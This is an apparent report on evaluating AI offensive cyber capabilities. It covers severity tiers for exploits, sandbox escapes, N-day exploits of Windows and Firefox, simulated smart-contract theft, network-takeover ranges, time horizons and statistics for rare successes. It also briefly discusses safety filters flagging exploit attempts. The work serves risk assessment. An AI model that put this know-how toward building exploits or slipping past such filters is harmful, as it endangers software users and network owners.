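If no attempt succeeds, the cost per success can't be calculated. Erol and colleagues treat it as infinite, which is correct if the model can never solve the task, but a run of failures doesn't prove it never will. Irregular asks evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up, because failure after $10,000 is much stronger evidence that the model can't solve the task than failure after $2.

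When an evaluation produces no successes, the amount spent also gives a rough lower limit on the average cost of a success. If that average were a third of the amount spent, the chance of seeing no successes would be about 5%. Spending $10,000 without a success therefore suggests that a success costs at least about $3,300 on average, while spending $2 without one suggests only that it costs at least about 67 cents. Both limits apply only to the harness and attempt budget the evaluator used.

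Irregular treats zero successes as a likely sign of a real limit to the model's ability. This gives the result too much weight when the evaluator has spent little. A model with a 1.7% success rate, as in the $224 example, would fail 100 times in a row about 18% of the time. After spending $381 on those attempts, the evaluator might conclude that the task was beyond the model, when another few hundred dollars would probably have produced a success.

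A useful report on an unsolved task would give the number of attempts, the limit on each, how many attempts hit that limit, the total tokens and dollars spent, and any human help. When McFadyen and colleagues tested models without feedback, 34% of TerminalBench attempts ran out of tokens, compared with 6% on FrontierMath. Most FrontierMath attempts ended because the model kept repeating its answer, so a higher limit alone would probably have helped little.

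## Scoring by severity

An attempt that fails to take over a program may still have crashed it, and an evaluator who records only the failure loses that information. In severity scoring, the evaluator ranks outcomes into severity tiers by how much harm each would enable, grades every attempt by the most harmful outcome it reached, and reports how many attempts ended in each tier. The Firefox 147 test has two tiers, partial control and a working exploit.

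### Ten takeovers in 7,000 attempts

Anthropic uses a five-tier severity scale, from a basic crash (tier 1) to complete control of what a program does next (tier 5). In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues used it to score models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, which Google runs to test such software continuously for flaws. Each model made one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, where a test feeds data into a program.

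| Most harmful outcome | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (each) | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 150–175 | 595 (tiers 1 and 2 together) |
| Tier 2 | about 100 | |
| Tier 3 | 1 | a handful (tiers 3 and 4 together) |
| Tier 4 | 0 | |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the share of entry points with any crash roughly doubled, from just under 4% to almost 9%, while full takeovers rose from none to ten. The rise from zero can't be expressed as a ratio, but luck is a poor explanation for it. If the two models were equally good at taking over programs, all ten takeovers would go to Mythos Preview only about once in a thousand such comparisons.

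An average score would have obscured this result. In a later version of the test, Anthropic scored the five tiers 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Those weights would have given April averages of about 1% for Opus 4.6 and between 2% and 4% for Mythos Preview. The ten takeovers would have contributed only 0.14 percentage points to Mythos Preview's average.

That later version is the test on about 830 entry points described earlier, limited to places where a crash is known to be possible. Anthropic reported these results in June:

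| Model | Any crash | Tier 2 or higher | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | 18.2% | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 31.1% | 12 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 32.4% | 13 |

Mythos Preview took control of 10 programs in the first version and 12 in the second, but its takeover rate rose from 0.14% to 1.4%, mainly because Anthropic had removed thousands of entry points where there may have been nothing to find. The same model would have crossed a safety threshold of "1% of targets" on the second list but fallen far short of it on the first. Counts per tier are therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator explains how it chose the targets.

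### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses a finer scale for 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives the vulnerable engine and the patch that repaired it, and has 300 turns to get as far as it can with the normal defences switched on. The benchmark divides the route from flaw to takeover into 16 capabilities, grouped in five tiers. Tier 1 is the highest, the reverse of Anthropic's numbering. A program checks each capability by setting random challenges that the exploit must pass in three separate rounds, so a model gets no credit for claiming success or reusing a memorised value.

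The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which a model reached each level at least once in three attempts. The sandbox is a barrier meant to confine any damage to the engine's own memory.

| Model | Reached the flawed code (Tier 5) | Triggered the flaw (Tier 4) | Gained some control inside the sandbox (Tier 3) | Got beyond the sandbox (Tier 2) | Ran its own code (top of Tier 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
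| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the test had scored only whether a model triggered the flaw, Mythos Preview would have led GPT-5.5 by 37 to 27. At the highest severity level, it led 18 to 0. In a second set of three attempts, the harness prompted models to continue when they stopped early. Across both sets, Cheng and colleagues counted 21 flaws on which Mythos Preview ran its own code at least once. No other model did so in the shared harness. GPT-5.5 did so in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, on one flaw in Lee and Brumley's paper and two on the later leaderboard.

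The average obscures most of the difference between the models. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview demonstrated a mean of 9.90 capabilities per attempt and GPT-5.5 a mean of 4.44, so a reader who saw only the means might think Mythos Preview was about twice as good.

Mythos Preview's attempts were expensive, at $204 each. The 123 attempts in the first set cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws the model fully exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws.

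Lee and Brumley argue that the other models stalled because their reasoning was limited, and that more turns would not have helped much. Their best evidence is that the stalled attempts did not cluster at the 300-turn limit. But this could also mean that the models gave up too soon, and reminders to continue raised GPT-5.5's count at Tier 3 from 13 flaws to 22. Lee and Brumley also say that each step up the ladder takes roughly ten times as many turns as the one before, but their own figures don't support this. Among the attempts that reached each stage, Mythos Preview took an average of 63 turns to first reach the flawed code, 139 to reach Tier 3 and 206 to reach Tier 2.

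Newer models have nearly saturated the benchmark. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 ran its own code in 222 of 410 attempts, or 54%. This isn't directly comparable to Mythos Preview's 21 of 41 flaws, or 51%, because Mythos Preview got credit for a flaw if any of six attempts worked. Counted by attempt, Mythos Preview reached at least Tier 2 in only 41 of the 123 attempts in the first set.

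OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. The software flaws in ExploitBench are old enough that exploits for them may have appeared in training data, so OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on these and Sol scored 11.5%. Part of the drop may come from a different way of counting, and the newer flaws may be harder. Still, Astra's score was 1.3 times Sol's on the old set and 3.4 times Sol's on the new one, so the old set no longer showed how far apart the two models were.

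### From published patches to exploits

When a company publishes a security patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes, then attack machines that haven't installed it. Security researchers call such a flaw an N-day. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how far models could get toward an exploit given only the patch.

The first test used 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Each model made three attempts per patch, of three million tokens each, to crash the unpatched version without crashing the patched one. In a second stage, it made three more attempts to turn each crash into a working exploit. The other test used 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. The highest level in that test was privilege escalation, where a user with few rights gains full control of the machine.

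| Model | Firefox crashes (of 18) | Firefox exploits | Windows crashes (of 21) | Windows privilege escalations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |

In both tests, Mythos Preview caused crashes for about a fifth to a quarter more patches than Opus 4.8. Its lead was far larger at the highest severity level, with eight exploits to two on Firefox and eight escalations to none on Windows. The samples are small, and the Firefox gap could just about be luck. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the Windows gap, because if the two models were equally good, a split that lopsided in Mythos Preview's favour would happen about once in 600 comparisons.

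The cost per success also rose steeply with severity. Mythos Preview's 18 Windows crashes cost about $2,200 in total, or $120 each, while its eight escalations cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Estimating the cost of an escalation from that of a crash would have given a figure too low by a factor of 16.

The crash counts don't show how reliably each model succeeded, because a patch counted if any of three attempts worked. The researchers therefore also ran 50 attempts per Firefox patch with the strongest models. Mythos Preview produced a crash every time for seven of the 18 patches, while Opus 4.8 did so for only one. So Mythos Preview was more reliable at producing crashes as well as at achieving more severe results.

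### Scoring by money stolen

Evaluators can score the severity of some attacks in dollars instead of inventing tiers. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and transfers funds automatically, so an evaluator can measure a successful attack by how much it would have stolen. Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench in 2025 from 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited. A model attacks a copy of the contract on a simulated blockchain, and the evaluator converts the stolen funds into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the original theft.

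Scoring by severity distinguishes between attacks that a pass/fail score would treat as equal. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both exploited a contract called FPC, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because it also used the same flaw against other pools of money.

However, the total depends on a few high-value contracts. On contracts that attackers exploited after the models' training data ended, the best results across models totaled $4.6 million from 19 contracts, and two of those contracts supplied 92% of it. Opus 4.5 exploited 13 contracts for $3.7 million. Without one of them, FPC, its total would have been about 95% lower with no change in its ability. Xiao, Killian and colleagues also found that an exploit's value depended mostly on how much money the contract held and had almost no correlation with the contract's complexity.

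For the same reason, growth in dollars can exaggerate growth in skill. Over about a year, the share of these later contracts that models could exploit rose from 2% to 56%, about 28-fold. The money from those exploits rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million, about 900-fold. The dollar increase fairly describes what a thief would have gained, but a reader could easily mistake it for the improvement in hacking skill.

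Cheng and colleagues later used 12 contracts that attackers had exploited since the start of 2026, with eight attempts at each. Mythos Preview took $35 million, $15 million more than the next model. They attribute the gap mainly to its being the only model to exploit all 12. No other model exploited one of the contracts, and only Opus 4.7 also exploited a second. With so few targets, the dollar gap reflects how much those contracts held more than how often each model would succeed on new ones.

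Dollars are most informative when an evaluator can set them against costs. Xiao, Killian and colleagues also ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. It found two exploitable ones, a success rate of 0.07%. The attempts cost $3,476 and the simulated takings were $3,694, for a profit of $218. An attack of this kind pays if

success rate × average takings > cost per attempt

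At a cost of $1.22 per attempt and revenue of $1,847 per success, the break-even success rate is 0.066%, and GPT-5 was barely above it. If a model succeeded ten times as often, with the same cost per attempt and revenue per success, its profit would be about $33,000, or 150 times as much, but a benchmark average would rise by less than one point. However, two successes are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the revenue per success fluctuates. One of the two flaws would have been worth about $2,500 at the time of the test and nearly $19,000 a few months earlier.

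### Weights and partial credit

Any evaluator who turns a ladder into a single score has to decide how much each rung is worth. Anthropic's equally spaced scores look harmless, but they treat five crashes as equal to one takeover. They also dilute the top tier. If S1 is the share of attempts that reach at least tier 1, S2 the share that reach at least tier 2, and so on, then

average score = (S1 + S2 + S3 + S4 + S5) / 5

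If the takeover rate rises by one point and the other shares stay the same, the average rises by only a fifth of a point. On the 830 entry points, Mythos 5 had nine more takeovers than Opus 5, which adds 0.9 points to the average even if all nine attempts would otherwise have ended in a plain crash.

The mean number of capabilities in ExploitBench has the same weakness. Two of the 16 capabilities are for reaching the flawed code, which models do mostly by reading the patch they were given, and another two are for taking control, the highest level. The mean gives both pairs equal weight. It can also be lower for a model that takes a direct route, because the harness ends an attempt as soon as the model runs its own code, even if it hasn't demonstrated all the lower capabilities. Epoch AI's chart of the benchmark also shows a single number, the average share of capabilities.

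The weights can also determine which of two models looks more dangerous. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained some control inside the sandbox on 16 flaws but never escaped. GPT-5.5 gained some control on 13 and escaped on two. An evaluator who gives a lot of credit for control inside the sandbox will rank Gemini first, while one who cares mainly about escapes will rank GPT-5.5 first. The gaps are small enough to be luck, but more data can't settle what the weights should be.

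Exact weights seem hard to justify. The costs in the patch study would make a Windows takeover worth about 16 crashes, but they measure how hard each is to produce, not how much harm it does. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley also works, offers a more practical basis by matching tiers to how defenders respond. Defenders typically put a crash in the ordinary repair queue, give high priority to a flaw that allows access beyond the sandbox, and patch immediately once someone can run their own code. These tiers need no weights, because each corresponds to a different decision. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) takes a similar approach with ExploitBench, reporting the share of attempts in the top two tiers as a separate figure.

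### Who sets the tiers

The ladders for software flaws rank them by how much technical control they give an attacker, which is only a rough guide to harm. The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found only lets an attacker crash a machine over the network, so by outcome alone it belongs on the bottom rung of Anthropic's ladder. A takeover of an obscure program that nobody exposes to the internet would score five times as much. Yet Carlini and colleagues warn that repeated crashes like those the OpenBSD flaw allows could bring down a company's network.

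Expert ratings made for other purposes can also go out of date. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 13 of those 14 and achieved full privilege escalation with one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues point out that Microsoft's ratings assume human attackers. Models may also help rate severity. When contractors reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports of new flaws, they agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%.

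Some scales rank tasks by difficulty instead of harm. The two are easy to confuse, but a difficult task need not be harmful. Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark sorts challenges from Easy to Elite. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges and 39% of the Hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, so the experts' ranking did not match the order of difficulty for that model.

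The people who define tiers often have a stake in the results. Anthropic designed the OSS-Fuzz ladder and uses it to assess its own models. Bugcrowd sells AI developers environments for training models to find and exploit flaws, and Lee and Brumley recommend using graders like theirs to provide training rewards. These groups have the expertise to build a good ladder, but a developer that trains a model on a ladder can no longer treat it as an independent test.

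Even an expert description of the tiers can obscure the difference that matters most to a defender, between control inside the sandbox and escape from it. Bugcrowd's announcement of ExploitBench says that GPT-5.5 bypassed the sandbox for around half of the flaws. In the paper, it escaped the sandbox on only one or two of the 41, depending on the harness. The "half" probably refers to the lower tier, which GPT-5.5 reached on 20 flaws in Codex.

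Finally, the designers of a severity scale have to choose its highest level. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) introduces KEX-bench, which grades the building blocks of an attack on an operating system's kernel but not full privilege escalation. A perfect score would therefore not show whether a model could complete the attack. ExploitBench does include running code, but it does not test whether the exploit would work on an unknown version of the engine or escape detection.

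### How much warning a ladder gives

The middle tiers of a severity scale could give early warning if models reached them some time before reaching the top tier. Anthropic's April test gave almost no such warning. Opus 4.6 had one result at tier 3 and none above it, and then Mythos Preview reached the top tier by taking control of ten programs. Mythos Preview itself had only a handful of results at tiers 3 and 4, which suggests that attempts good enough to get that far often reached the top tier.

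ExploitBench would have given somewhat better warning. According to Cheng and colleagues, no model before Opus 4.6 made any progress inside the sandbox, so a rise at Tier 3 came before the first exploits. But Lee and Brumley published the benchmark in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so nobody could have acted on it. An alarm at Tier 2 would have been almost useless, because Mythos Preview went on to run its own code on 18 of the 21 flaws where it got beyond the sandbox. For an evaluator who needs time to prepare safeguards, the useful alarm is at the last tier that models reach well before the top tier. Identifying that tier takes data from several generations of models.

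Scoring near misses can help too. On Windows, Opus 4.8 built most of the parts of an exploit in several attempts but never managed to combine them. A count of escalations gives it a zero, the same as a model that couldn't crash Windows at all. A severity scale with a level for building those parts would have placed Opus 4.8 one level below escalation.

The same tiers can show how well safeguards work. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench attempts, after 27 turns on average. Mythos Preview had needed an average of 63 turns to reach the flawed code, so most flagged attempts had probably achieved very little. How much protection this 99% detection rate provides depends on which tier the other three attempts reached.

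## Tasks of many steps: partial progress and full completion

When an attack has many steps that each depend on the earlier ones, the average number of steps a model completes can rise modestly while completed attacks become many times as common.

### How errors compound

Suppose an attack has n steps that a model must complete in order. Each succeeds with probability q, whatever happened before, and a single failure ends the attempt. Then:

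full completion = q^n

The chance of completing at least k steps is q^k, so the average number of steps completed is q + q² + … + q^n. For an attack of 32 steps:

| Success rate per step (q) | Error rate per step | Average steps completed | Full completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.08% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 8.7 | 3.4% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 0.975 | 2.5% | 21.7 | 44% |
| 0.9875 | 1.25% | 26.2 | 67% |

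The error rate halves from each row to the next. Halving it from 20% to 10% makes full completion 43 times as common, while the average number of steps only doubles. Going from 2.5% to 1.25% makes full completion 1.5 times as common. Halving the error rate roughly takes the square root of the completion rate, so 0.01% becomes about 1%, and 1% becomes about 10%. Ordinary gains in reliability can therefore multiply a completion rate that is close to zero.

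The size of the jump also depends on the number of steps in the attack. If the per-step success rate q rises from 0.90 to 0.95, full completion becomes 1.7 times as common for 10 steps, 5.6 times for 32 and about 220 times for 100. Two evaluators could compare the same pair of models and report very different ratios because one built a longer test.

Something similar happened when Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. On short challenges that test one skill at a time, average success rose from 94% to 100% in network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws. On multi-stage scenarios, it more than doubled, to 59%. Compounding alone can't explain that 59%, because a model with perfect scores on the separate skills would then finish nearly every scenario. The scenarios must also require something the short challenges don't test, perhaps evading detection or deciding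 what to do next.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range that simulates an attack on a corporate network from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody is defending. The first two rows below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and the last two from its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which tested a newer version of Mythos Preview.

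| Model | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 |

Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the average share of the attack completed rose from half to about two-thirds. An attacker would care more about how often each model took over the network, which rose from zero in ten attempts to three in ten. With so few attempts, that difference could be chance.

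The average number of steps completed is, by itself, a poor measure of how often a model finishes the task. A model that always stopped at step 22 would average 22 steps and never finish, but it would have the same average as a model that finished 69% of its attempts and failed at the first step in the rest.

The simple formula can supply the missing figures, but not very accurately. A completion rate of 30% over 32 steps implies that q is 0.963, and a rate of 60% implies 0.984, so the later checkpoint would have needed to cut its errors per step by more than half. At 0.963, the formula predicts an average of about 18 steps, but the observed average was 22. The formula is further off for the seven failed attempts, predicting an average of 12 steps when they must have averaged about 18.

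Calculating completion rates from the average number of steps completed gives the opposite error. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps implies a rate of 46%, and Opus 4.6's average of 16 implies 22%, both higher than the observed rates. Ten attempts are too few to rule out luck, but there are good reasons to expect the formula to fail.

### Hard steps and second tries

One reason is that steps differ in difficulty. Suppose that step 20 succeeds only 35% of the time and each of the other 31 steps succeeds 99.5% of the time. The completion rate is then 30% and the average is 22 steps completed, which matches both of Mythos Preview's figures. Other combinations of success rates would fit too, so this doesn't show that step 20 was the obstacle.

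If the hard step came fifth instead, the completion rate would still be 30%, but the average number of steps would drop to 13. The average therefore depends on where the designers happened to put the hard steps.

A bottleneck like this also makes growth in the completion rate depend mostly on the hard step. Making the other 31 steps perfect would raise the completion rate only from 30% to 35%, while doubling the success rate on the hard step would raise it to 60%. A model that can never pass the hard step will complete no attempts, however much it improves on the other steps, but once it learns to pass that step, it may complete most of them.

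AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, seems to have had a bottleneck. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed this simulated industrial attack, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. Its failure to finish was almost no evidence of how it would do on the steps it never reached. The three completions mentioned earlier came from the later checkpoint.

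Another reason is that a mistake rarely ends an attempt. A model can try something else when a command fails. Suppose each try at a step works 60% of the time. With one try per step, a model would complete 32 steps less than once in ten million attempts. With three independent tries per step it would complete them 12% of the time, and with five, 72%. This is probably one reason why larger token budgets help so much on ranges. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making more progress as its budget approached the limit of 100 million tokens. Further tries help much less if the model fails because it lacks the knowledge the step requires.

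Publishing the pass rate for each step, among attempts that reached it, would show where models get stuck. It would also distinguish a model that makes small errors at every step from one held back by a single remaining step, and the second kind could improve much more suddenly.

### Zero Energy

AISI has since built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports results from the hardest so far, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the model to find. Without a planned route, there is no obvious list of steps to count, so full completion is the natural measure.

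| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. All the models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.

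A jump from completing no attempts to completing all of them is hard to explain by compounding. To go from finishing 5% of attempts to finishing 90%, a model would have to cut its error rate per step nearly thirtyfold. It seems more likely that Sol faced an obstacle it could pass very rarely or not at all. AISI's account of the runs supports this. It reports that both Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research", testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. AISI also notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so its true success rate may not be zero.

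Neither Astra model failed a completed run, so completion rates can't distinguish them. However, GPT-6.2 Astra took between a third and half as much time and money as the other model.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of the test. A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they effectively started with a foothold, though without login credentials. The range was also smaller than most corporate networks. It had automated security controls, but no security team watched for the attack or responded to it.

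These limits could matter a lot because the chances of success at each stage multiply. If a model could get a foothold from outside in only one of 20 attempts, a 100% completion rate from the inside would become 5% for the whole attack. Similarly, if every step carried a 5% chance of alerting someone who then stopped the attack, only 19% of 32-step attacks would go unnoticed to the end. These figures are hypothetical, but they are a reason not to apply completion rates from undefended ranges to defended companies. In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that start with a foothold.

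### Does the error rate stay constant?

The simple formula also assumes that a model is as accurate on the last step as on the first. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task made up of easy steps that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

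Seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, a model would take about 69 turns to fall to a 50% chance.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers a model's history contained, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still susceptible, although they stayed almost perfect when the history contained no errors. The researchers also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent benchmarks.

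If the error rate grows during an attempt, long attacks are harder than the formula implies. However, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not become more error-prone after their own mistakes, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Today's leading models all reason this way, so the effect may be much weaker in them.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words leading models could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. They turn the compounding formula around to give the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to s:

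H = ln(s) / ln(q)

By this formula, GPT-5 was right on 99.990% of steps and Claude 4 Sonnet on 99.948%. A benchmark of single steps would show a difference of 0.04 percentage points and look saturated. On a task of 10,000 steps, the same rates would give GPT-5 a 36% chance of success and Claude 4 Sonnet about 0.6%, a ratio of more than 60.

This calculation extrapolates well beyond the lengths tested, and adding up numbers is very different from attacking a network. A model could in principle add many of the numbers in parallel, and the measure of success doesn't account for the possibility that a model corrects its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for doing well on long real-world tasks.

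### Time horizons

Most tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps, so evaluators often measure a task's length by the time a human expert would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is predicted to succeed four times out of five. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours usually spends far less than 12 hours on a task of that length, because models tend to work much faster than people.

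METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the usual method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and records their times. It then runs each model six times per task and fits a curve to the results. With human time on a logarithmic scale, the curve is:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

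Even at the 50% horizon, the curve doesn't show how much success rates differ between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. A 1% success rate on much longer tasks could likewise mean a small chance of solving each task or reliable success on a few of them.

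### From 50% to 1%

A 50% horizon can't show how often a model succeeds on tasks ten times as long. Consider three models that all have a 50% horizon of 12 hours but different slopes:

| Slope (β) | 80% horizon | Predicted success on a 120-hour task | Length at which success falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 hours | 1% | about 120 hours |
| 1 | 3 hours | 9% | about 1,190 hours |
| 0.67 | 1.5 hours | 18% | about 11,800 hours |

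The 1% length ranges from three working weeks to about six working years. The model with the shortest 80% horizon, which looks the least reliable, has the longest 1% length.

The slope is also uncertain. In March 2026 METR warned that its fitted curve is very sensitive to how models do on very easy tasks, which tends to make the slope too shallow. For recent models, it found that other reasonable curves could lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to the middle model in the table, its 50% and 80% horizons would be 7.8 and 6 hours, and its 1% length would drop from about 1,190 hours to 19. A few failures on tasks that take minutes can therefore greatly change the estimated 1% length.

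Even if the slope were known, predictions for long tasks could be wrong because the curve may have the wrong shape. If errors compounded at a constant rate per hour of human work, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours and would complete 0.1% of 120-hour tasks. METR's type of curve, drawn through the same two horizons, predicts 6%, nearly sixty times as much.

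Using the horizon for a lower success rate, such as 20%, doesn't solve this problem if it comes from the same curve. In January, METR noted that two parameters are too few to fit the top and bottom of the curve separately, so improving on tasks near the 20% horizon can lower the 80% horizon. A model that starts to succeed occasionally on long tasks could therefore seem to have become less reliable on short ones.

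### Running out of long tasks

Better curves would need more data from long tasks, but evaluators have few such tasks. In March 2026, METR had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and since May it has labelled any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four reliably. For someone worried about rare successes, those two counts are probably more useful than the 12-hour figure.

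In June, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit on the model's abilities, and reported that it could not find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that none of the public models METR had previously evaluated had solved. METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone.

AISI has the same difficulty in cybersecurity. In February 2026 it estimated that 80% horizons on its narrow cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. But its longest task takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. With a tight limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth every time when AISI removed the limit. Since the models hardly ever failed, the results can't show where their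 success rates start to fall or how steeply. AISI keeps the limit partly because without it the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

GPT-5.5 nevertheless finished The Last Ones, which would take a human an estimated 20 hours, in only three of ten attempts, even though AISI's range tests allow far more tokens. Its success rate may fall steeply between 12 and 20 hours, or a network attack may be harder than a self-contained puzzle of the same length. AISI leaves the ranges out of its horizon estimates because it had only two, so we can't use its curve to choose between these explanations.

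METR released a longer set of tasks in November 2026 with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR also added more open-ended tasks, on which the models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

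Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of task. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with those OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the charts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. That is a fair warning for anyone predicting how much ordinary office work a model can take over. The gap is less reassuring about attacks, because exploits are easy to check and a model with a low 80% horizon can still succeed often on much longer tasks.

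Running a long attack many times removes the need to extrapolate. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, a hundred attempts would cost about $17,000, though a model that often failed might cost more.

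## Estimating success rates close to zero

Even after a hundred failures in a row, a model's true success rate could be as high as 3%. To find this limit, you look for the highest rate at which such a run of failures would still happen 5% of the time. For n independent attempts, setting the chance that all of them fail, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05 gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

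| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

When the number of attempts n is above about 30, the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

A few successes don't narrow the estimate much. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for its success rate. A model would have about a 2.5% chance of three or more successes if its true rate were 7%, and the same chance of three or fewer if it were 65%.

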